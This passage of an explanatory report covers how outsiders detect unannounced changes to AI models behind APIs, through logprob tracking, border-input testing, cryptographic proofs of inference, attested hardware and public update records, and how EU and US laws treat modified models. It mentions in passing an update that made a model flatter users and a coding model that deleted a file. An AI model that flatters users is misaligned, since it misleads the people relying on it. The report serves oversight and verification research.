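The researchers contacted some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 involved new weights. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the company had altered the software that converts numbers into text.

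### Why near-ties expose tiny changes

Logprob tracking works only if the API returns logprobs. The researchers tried every reachable endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and only 23 percent returned them. Several of the same researchers developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the output tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

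A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can make the model choose one of them nearly every time. The table shows the effect of an update that raises a rival token's logit by 0.05 when only two tokens are possible.

| Prompt | Temperature | Share of replies with the original token, before | After |
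|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens exactly tied | 1 | 50% | 48.8% |
| Two tokens exactly tied | 0.01 | 50% | 0.7% |
| One token ahead by 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| One token ahead by 2 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature magnifies differences between logits, because sampling divides each logit by the temperature. A gap of 0.05 at a temperature of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 5 at a temperature of 1. If one token is well ahead, lowering the temperature strengthens its lead and hides the update. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the noise if the prompt's top tokens are tied, and vanishes if one token is clearly ahead.

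Exact ties should almost never occur, because logits can take so many values. In practice they are fairly common, which the researchers attribute to rounding and to the noise from busy servers. B3IT finds and uses them in three steps:

1. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one reply.
2. The tester sends each of these border inputs 50 more times and records how often each token appears.
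3. Later, the tester sends them a few more times and compares the new replies with the old ones.

### How many replies are enough

The simplest form of the test reports a change if any token appears in one set of replies but not in the other. Suppose k tokens are tied, and the tester collects n₁ replies at the start and n₂ later. If the model hasn't changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

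k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If an update breaks the tie so that the model always outputs the same one of the original tokens, the probability of missing the change is at most (1/k)^n₁.

With k = 2, an unchanged model behaves like a fair coin. The probability that n tosses all land on the same side is 2 × (½)^n, so the false-alarm limit becomes

2(½)^n₁ + 2(½)^n₂

The test misses a broken tie only if the first n₁ replies were all the token that later won, which has probability (½)^n₁.

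| Replies collected each time | False alarm, at most | Missed change, at most | Lowest possible total for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The last column comes from the researchers' proof that no test of such a prompt can have a combined error below (½)^(n+1). B3IT's combined limit is ten times that, but each additional reply halves both, so B3IT needs only a few more replies to bring its limit down to the same value.

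The researchers collect 50 replies at the start and only three at each later check. This makes a missed change extremely unlikely, but with a single border input it would give a false alarm about a quarter of the time, when an unchanged model happens to give three matching replies. They therefore use five border inputs, measure how far the token shares have moved for each on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the results. An even tie that collapses to one token scores 0.5. An unchanged model would score that high only if its three replies matched on each of the five inputs, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

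On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67. Logprob tracking was slightly better than B3IT where logprobs were available. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

### Eight changes in 23 days

In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. They checked these once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the average score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition.

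One of the eight changes matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI said it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3, a different model with twice as many weights. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on 23 January that it was replacing that model with a newer version, so the other two hosts may have done the same, but this is a guess.

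Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days would amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes became more common. B3IT may have detected smaller changes.

In a later search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input for 78 percent of them. They couldn't use the method on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token a user sees comes after the hidden text. This is a serious limitation because many models now reason before they answer.

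### New weights or new software?

None of these tests can distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version and quantization at the next check. It also detected a switch to different serving software, although the weights were the same.

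In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Stability Monitor also checked several companies serving the same version of Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable, while almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. Leshin and colleagues don't report that DeepInfra changed any weights.

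The most detailed label available from a provider changes too often to be good evidence of new weights. OpenAI's older API attaches a "system fingerprint" to each response to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the fingerprints of 69,600 responses. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Even for the steadiest, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, the most common fingerprint accounted for only 18.8 percent of responses. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint, and its newer API doesn't include it.

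Logprob tracking is still useful as a cheap first check. Ines's firm could run it every hour and repeat its check of contract summaries only after an alarm. A hardware change that shifted the logprobs but left the summaries just as accurate wouldn't matter much to the firm.

### Apps, obstruction and terms of service

All these methods need an API that lets the tester send exactly the same input each time. In a consumer app, the system prompt and saved memories may change between tests, so sending "x" to ChatGPT in March and June would compare the whole product at those two times, not just the model.

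Testing a company's API can't reliably show whether its chatbot has changed, because the two may run different versions of the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API and found that none disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

A provider can also make testing harder, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Logprob tracking needs only one token, so paying for 16 would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap. A provider could block the method entirely by refusing to return logprobs.

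A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognise the test prompts and return the old answers. A prompt such as "x", sent every hour, would be easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis propose two sets of prompts: a public set that lets anyone repeat the test, and a private set that is regularly replaced. If the answers change only for the private prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. The private prompts would also need to look like ordinary traffic and come from various accounts and places.

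Terms of service can discourage testing too. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of nine API providers either prohibit benchmarking or have rules against competing uses that could cover it. Cohere, one of the best-scoring companies in their transparency study, explicitly forbids it.

### A model updated every five hours

If an outsider could get logprobs from a model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, sending it "x" once an hour would give five readings of each version. Ten readings can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the lowest possible p-value for two consecutive versions would be 2/252, or 0.8 percent, which is low enough to detect a clear change.

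With so many comparisons, however, a 5 percent threshold would produce a false alarm about every four days even if the company stopped updating the model. Ten readings an hour would allow a much stricter threshold and cost about $1.40 a year. A Composer update uses far more data than TinyChange's single training step on one conversation, so it would probably be easier to detect.

The rules from the two field studies would probably miss these updates, because both are designed to detect a sudden change between stable periods. In the logprob study, each 24-hour window would contain about five versions of the model. If every update moved the average logprobs by 0.05 in the same direction, adjacent windows would always differ by about 0.24. That is below the rule's minimum of 1.0 and no larger than the endpoint's recent average difference, which would also be 0.24. B3IT's rule requires four stable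 days before a change, but the model would have 19 updates in that time.

Stability Monitor has the opposite problem because it takes a new baseline after every alarm, so it would probably report change after change, as it did for DeepInfra. An outsider couldn't tell from the alarms alone whether a model was in constant training or the server was unreliable.

Comparing each reading with the first one, as well as with the previous day's, could help distinguish training from server noise. Noise should make the logprobs vary around the same values for weeks, whereas repeated training should move them progressively further away. If each update moved them by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, their typical distance from the first reading would grow with the square root of the number of updates. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, they would typically be ten times as far from it as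 after one.

An outsider could use logprobs to estimate how often a company retrains a model and notice if it stopped. The logprobs wouldn't show whose data the company had used or whether the model had become worse at its job. A/B tests would also make the results harder to interpret, because the outsider's account might switch between checkpoints during the experiment.

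## Verifying the weights with the provider's cooperation

A provider that wants to prove its model hasn't changed can offer better evidence than the model's answers. It can publish a short fingerprint of the weights that testers examined, which is easy, and then show that each answer came from weights with that fingerprint, which is hard.

### What a hash proves

If a testing body examines a chatbot, computes the hash of the weights file and publishes the hash in its report, the provider can't later pass off another file as the one in the report, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Cryptographers call a published value like this a commitment.

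In June the testers ask for the file again, and its hash matches the one from March. This proves only that the provider still has the March weights. Those weights could be on a backup disk while the servers run something newer. Attaching the hash to every answer wouldn't help, because a server running different weights could attach the same hash. The testers need evidence about the computation that produced the answer.

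### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a claim without learning the secret behind it, which in this case is the weights. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and there is a cheap way to check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a server claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = C = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 10), and calculates Br = (75, 101), then A(Br) = (277, 629). Cr is also (277, 629), so the claim passes. If the server had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would have been (277, 639). With random numbers from a very large range, a wrong table almost never passes.

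Proof systems use a more elaborate version in which the checker never sees the tables. The provider proves that a few combined values agree with the commitment. For steps other than multiplication, it proves that each input-output pair is in a list of permitted pairs.

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) applied this approach to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took 986 seconds, proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran a later public version of the code on a different GPU and estimated about 25.5 minutes per proof for a 32-layer model.

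Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve and describes it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system and compares the two.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights |
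| Tokens proved per second on one chip | 2.6 | 111 | 44 |
| Size of a proof | 0.19 megabytes | 18.8 megabytes | 141 megabytes |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |

The chips differ, so part of the speed-up comes from newer hardware. Proving is still far slower than answering. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer.

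FlashProve's default proof covers only one token. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but more loosely. It doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore suited to open models.

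Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between servers. On one collection of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most probable token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. Testers would therefore have to examine the whole-number model itself.

A provider could keep costs down by proving only a random sample of its answers. If proving an answer costs 50 times as much as generating it, proving one in 1,000 adds 5 percent to the computing bill. If 1 percent of answers came from the wrong weights, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The provider would have to record all its answers before learning which ones the checker had picked.

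*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks within the computation of a single answer. The provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values, then reveals a few that the checker selects. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on different models producing clearly different intermediate values, and two versions of a model separated by one small update may not.

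### Fingerprints and shared randomness

A checker who has a copy of the weights can use methods that need much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens, packs each set into 258 bytes and sends it with the answer. Large values are less affected by rounding than small ones, so they stay nearly the same on different chips. The checker runs the finished answer through the trusted copy in one pass and compares the values. One pass is much faster than generating the answer token by token.

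Runs of the same model and prompt on different chips and software disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 values, by the paper's main measure. Different models disagreed on at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. TOPLOC flags a run when more than 38 values disagree, and it made no mistakes in these tests. However, online training makes slight updates to a model, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight updates to a fine-tuned model are much harder to detect.

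*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a training run that relied on strangers' computers. Validators checked the strangers' work, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. They could check a random sample of batches because nobody knew in advance which ones they would choose.

A fingerprint shows that the model could have processed a piece of text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could produce the answer some other way and compute a valid fingerprint afterwards. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token.

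Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's logit and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise. Here is one choice at a temperature of 1, with invented numbers.

| Token | Logit | Shared noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "must" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "shall" | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "may" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

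If the answer contains "must" where it should contain "shall", the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap even when the provider is honest, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected a model quantized to four bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. It requires no extra computation from the provider. The main experiments tested quantization, wrong settings and software bugs, so they don't show how well the method would detect further training.

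Customers can't use either method on a closed model, because they don't have its weights. The provider could run the checks itself, or an outside body could securely keep a copy of the tested weights. For open models, customers can already check answers at temperature zero without a shared seed. But a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

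### Letting the hardware vouch for the weights

A trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed server that Google uses for Gboard, can prove to customers what software it is running. When the environment starts, its chip computes a hash of the software and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If that software loads only weights that match the commitment, a customer who checks the signature knows which weights are in use. An encrypted connection to the environment then shows that the answers come from it.

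Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* after finding weaknesses in the alternatives. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, but accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than chance. When asked about themselves, models usually gave the right family name, but fewer than 5 percent of answers about size or quantization were right, and a system prompt could make a model claim to be Llama.

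Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues developed to compare whole answers, also did badly on the smaller models, detecting quantization less than 20 percent of the time. A provider can weaken the test further by sending only some requests to the substitute model. Logprobs gave stronger evidence where providers returned them.

Secure hardware adds much less overhead than a cryptographic proof, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the declared protection for Nvidia's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters because the provider often physically controls the machine.

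Of these methods, hardware attestation is the closest to ordinary commercial use. dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference*, an informal survey from May 2026, lists Tinfoil's Modelwrap, which links a cryptographic commitment to the weights with the sealed environment's signed hash. Cryptographic proofs are further from that stage. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic calls "intermediate progress", according to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). Attestable launched in 2026 and made performance claims for zero-knowledge proofs, but by 12 August outsiders had no way to rerun its benchmarks, according to noze. Anthropic wrote in November that users currently can't check that answers come from the model the developer names.

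### Would a small update show?

Most of this research is meant to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. An unannounced training update is harder to detect, because the old and new weights may give the same answer to most questions.

| Method | Who can check | Would it reveal one small update? |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Anyone with the commitment | Only when the update changes a token that the proof covers |
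| Internal fingerprints | Someone with a copy of the weights | Possibly not |
| Shared random seed | Someone with a copy of the weights | Perhaps, with enough tokens |
| Secure hardware | Anyone with the commitment | Yes, if the software checks the weights as it loads them |

A cryptographic proof shows that the committed weights would have produced the answer, so a provider could serve newer weights and run the old ones only to make proofs. The proof would pass whenever both sets of weights gave the same answer. If the proof covers the whole answer, this does the customer no harm, because the tested model would have given the same answer. But a proof of a single token gives little evidence that the tested model would have produced the rest of the reply.

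These methods can show that the rest of the product is unchanged only if the commitment covers more than the weights. Grok's worst failures in 2025 involved its system prompt. To rule out a similar change, a provider would have to include the hidden system prompt in the commitment.

### Evaluators inside the company

A person with access to the servers could check the weights without any new cryptography. She could compute the hash of the file that a production server had loaded, compare it with the hash in the safety report, and read the deployment records to see when the file last changed.

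Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

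Employee-level access could be enough to check deployed weights, but only if it includes production servers. An evaluator whose agreed task is to study a model's reasoning might not need access to those servers, so an agreement meant to cover the identity of deployed weights should specify that. The result would be easy to publish because a hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. It would go out of date at the next update, so the evaluator would need to repeat the check or monitor the deployment system continuously.

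### A public record of updates

A simple public record could have one entry for each set of weights, giving its hash, the date it went live, the reason for the update and the tests the company reran. The company would publish each entry before release and never edit it afterwards. This would be little work for a model like GPT-4o, with a major update every two months. Users would have learned from the April 2025 entry that the weights had changed and that no launch test measured sycophancy.

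Such a record would be harder to keep for Cursor's five-hour cycle, which would produce about 144 entries a month. Software would have to write them, and could easily fill in the hash, date and test scores. The stated reason would be almost useless, because it would be "five hours of user feedback" in nearly every entry. It would be more informative to record any change to the reward signal or the data filters, since those caused Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions.

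| Field | Example for a model updated every five hours |
|---|---|
| Hash | Computed automatically from the weights file |
| Time live and share of users | 09:00 to 14:00, half of Auto users |
| Reason | Routine update; reward signal unchanged since 3 November |
| Tests rerun | Automated coding and safety tests, with scores |
| Last fully evaluated version | Its hash, and the difference in test scores since then |

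The last field is needed because hashes don't show how much a model has changed. Two versions that differ by one weight have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models. The comparison of test scores would also expose a slow decline that Cursor's checks between updates could miss.

Each answer should also include the hash, so that a programmer whose file Composer deleted could report the exact model version. Outsiders could compare the record with the logprob readings that Chauvin and colleagues collect, and ask the provider about any shift that has no matching entry in the record.

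A commitment suitable for cryptographic proofs would take more computation than a plain hash. At zkLLM's rate, committing to a trillion weights would take one chip about 21 hours, so Cursor would need at least five chips to keep up with its updates. The design for commercial APIs in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) needs 32 to 64 bytes of storage per weight, or 32 to 64 terabytes for each version of a trillion-weight model.

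A public record is unsuitable for personal adapters. A million adapters updated daily would add a million entries a day, and the timing of each entry could reveal when the adapter's owner had used the product. The company could instead publish the hash of the shared model and give each customer a private record of their adapter.

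## What the law requires developers to disclose about updates

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that make AI developers document their most advanced models, but none of these laws requires a public record of every change to the weights. They require new documents for a model that is new or has changed enough, and often let the developer decide how much change is enough. Several of the rules don't apply yet.

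| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to late 2027 or 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

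### In Europe, an updated model is still the same model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. If training took more than 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

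Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They give some of it to companies that build products on the model, and show the rest to regulators on request. Ordinary users have no right to see either part and can read only the public summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's template, providers should update this summary every six months if they keep training the model on new data, or sooner if the change is significant.

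The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a model remains the same model however long its provider keeps training it after release. Under this reading, OpenAI could have updated GPT-4o every two months for a decade without creating a new model. The provider's duties continue throughout, but no update automatically requires the provider to start them again.

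A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if its own training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For example, a start-up that adapts an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a provider only if it uses more than 10²⁵ of its own, and even then its duties cover only what it changed. Cursor likewise adapted an open model when it built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

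Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third compute threshold, but it also reports from experience that fine-tuning on fairly small datasets can quickly make a material difference to a model's abilities. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, instead uses changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. That seems a better basis, but it also needs a threshold, because logprob tracking can detect a single training step on one conversation, which is too small a change to make a new model.

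The most specific European rule about updates is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why a systemic-risk model is acceptably safe. The company must update this report if it has reason to think something has materially undermined the explanation, for example further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

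### High-risk systems that go on learning

Suppose a retailer uses a program that ranks job applicants, and the program's maker retrains it every month on recent applications. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so before release the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The maker must complete a new assessment if it later makes a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

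Monthly retraining doesn't have to count as one. *Recital 128* of the Act exempts changes in a system that continues to learn, provided that the maker determined those changes in advance and included them in the conformity assessment. The maker could specify where the new data will come from, which tests each version must pass and how far the results may move. For example, the plan might require that women reach the shortlist at least 90 percent as often as equally qualified men. An update with a figure of 93 percent would fall within the plan, and one with 85 percent would not. (These numbers are invented.)

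Article 15 also requires developers to prevent biased outputs from distorting a learning system's later inputs. For example, if a retailer's hiring program never shortlists people who have taken time off work, the retailer never hires them, and the next month's data contains no evidence that they would have done well.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, points out that makers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves fewer updates to reassess. The paper also describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The company that trained the model may regard the new version as the same model, but the vendor has to consider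 whether its own product has changed substantially.

None of these requirements binds the maker of a hiring tool yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification when CERRE's paper appeared in June.

### How American medical software gets approval for future updates

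The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some software updates before they exist. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance from 2024 asks for three parts:

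1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan. The software tells medical staff without specialist training how to move the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA singled out the manufacturer's use of a change control plan in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices. Under a change control plan, a manufacturer could retrain a device on more images and release the new version if it met the agreed standard. If the software started diagnosing heart disease, it would have a different purpose and need a new application.

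The scheme works because the device has a narrow job and cardiologists can judge whether an image is good enough. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to improve at whatever users reward would not qualify, and it is hard to write a much more specific plan for a general chatbot. A coding model is a more promising candidate because its developer could at least promise that every version would pass the same programming and security tests.

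### Three state laws and an undefined phrase

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". New York and Illinois use the same words, New York in the final text of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

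| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a substantial update | The public, by the day of deployment | The same | The same, with risk summaries that software can read |
| Who learns of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The state emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
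| Further checks | The developer must follow its own framework | The same, and the state office can add reporting rules | The same, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three laws defines "substantially". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* makes this point about the Illinois law. Instead, each law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modified model needs a new report. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own rule for deciding this, but the laws set no minimum standard for that rule.

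Past frameworks give some reason to worry about this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks and found a median score of 17 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. A framework that combined the best work of every company would have scored only 39 percent. Some commitments also appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a reason within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see when a company loosens its test.

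The Illinois Act requires developers to publish a framework starting in 2028, but it gives no separate start date for transparency reports. Read literally, it requires developers to report substantial modifications from January 2027, a year before they must explain how they identify one. However, the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) puts the start of the reports in 2028 as well.

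Even when a report is due, it may say little about the update. The basic version lists the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. After a routine retraining, only the release date would normally change. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which would be more informative. But these assessments cover dangers such as help with biological weapons that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so they would not cover a model that flatters its users.

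The deadlines for reporting incidents don't apply to updates, because an update is not in itself an incident. An unauthorised change to the weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Grok's prompt problems in 2025 would probably not have counted as incidents. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish a report would face no fine under these laws.

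All three laws define deployment to exclude access that a company gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company that uses online training, sending new checkpoints to users to learn from their reactions, might argue that it is developing the model rather than deploying it. That argument looks weak when the users are paying customers doing their own work, but the laws don't address this case directly.

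A less prominent California law, AB 2013, may cover more updates. According to SB 53's preamble, AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation about their training data whenever they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification to one. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification to include retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works or performs, and it sets no minimum amount of computing. Developers must describe their data, but they don't have to disclose how the update changed the model.

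### Two imagined products

Suppose one company trains a chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It then retrains the chatbot every month on users' conversations, using another 10²⁴ operations each time, without changing the chatbot's name. A second company trains a coding agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and updates its weights every five hours. Both companies are large and sell their products in Europe and the United States.

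| Rules | Chatbot, monthly | Coding agent, every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose rules | Always the same model, with documentation kept current | The same, though a description of any one version would be out of date within hours |
| EU Code of Practice, if the company has signed | A new risk report before release if the update materially undermines the old one | The same decision before every release, about 144 times a month |
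| EU high-risk rules, once they apply | A new assessment for a hiring product built on the chatbot, unless the first one covered such updates | The same for any high-risk product built on the agent |
| The three states' frontier laws | Not covered, because training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | A public report when an update meets the company's own test |
| AB 2013 | New data documentation if performance changes materially | The same |
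| FDA plan, if the product were a medical device | Approval in advance for specific changes that pass agreed tests | The same, with automatic tests fast enough for each update |

The chatbot would eventually come under the state laws, which count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The 51st monthly update would bring its total above 10²⁶ operations and make it a frontier model, even if that update were no larger or more important than the one before.

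Neither product's users would necessarily hear about an ordinary update. A customer of the coding agent might get a report at launch and nothing more for a year. State registration wouldn't inform them either. New York opened its register to large developers in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported, but the form covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, which new weights don't affect.

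### When many small changes add up

Suppose the coding agent's maker decides that a version is substantially modified if its score on a test of hacking ability is at least two points higher than the previous version's. Each update raises the score by 0.01 points. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Time since the last report | Updates | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the version in the report |
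|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 144 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 6 weeks | About 200 | 0.01 | About 2 |
| 1 year | 1,752 | 0.01 | 17.52 |

By the end of the year, the agent could be far better at hacking than the one in the published risk assessment, even though no single update came near the threshold. If the company compared each version with the one in its last report, it would have to publish a new report about every six weeks. Although the laws don't specify this comparison, a state attorney general could argue that it is the right one, since the last report describes the "existing" model that the public knows about.

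The EU's one-third test could miss gradual change in the same way. The start-up that adapts an open model might add 2 × 10²⁴ operations of training a month. Each update would be a fifth of the amount that makes the company a provider, but six together would exceed it. The start-up would then have new duties only if regulators count the updates together.

Small changes can also accumulate across several products. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The maker of the first program retrains it on newer patients under a plan approved in advance, and its estimates for elderly people improve. The alarm program now receives estimates with a slightly different meaning and may become less reliable, although nobody has changed it and each maker could have followed its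 own plan.

### Should developers report every update?

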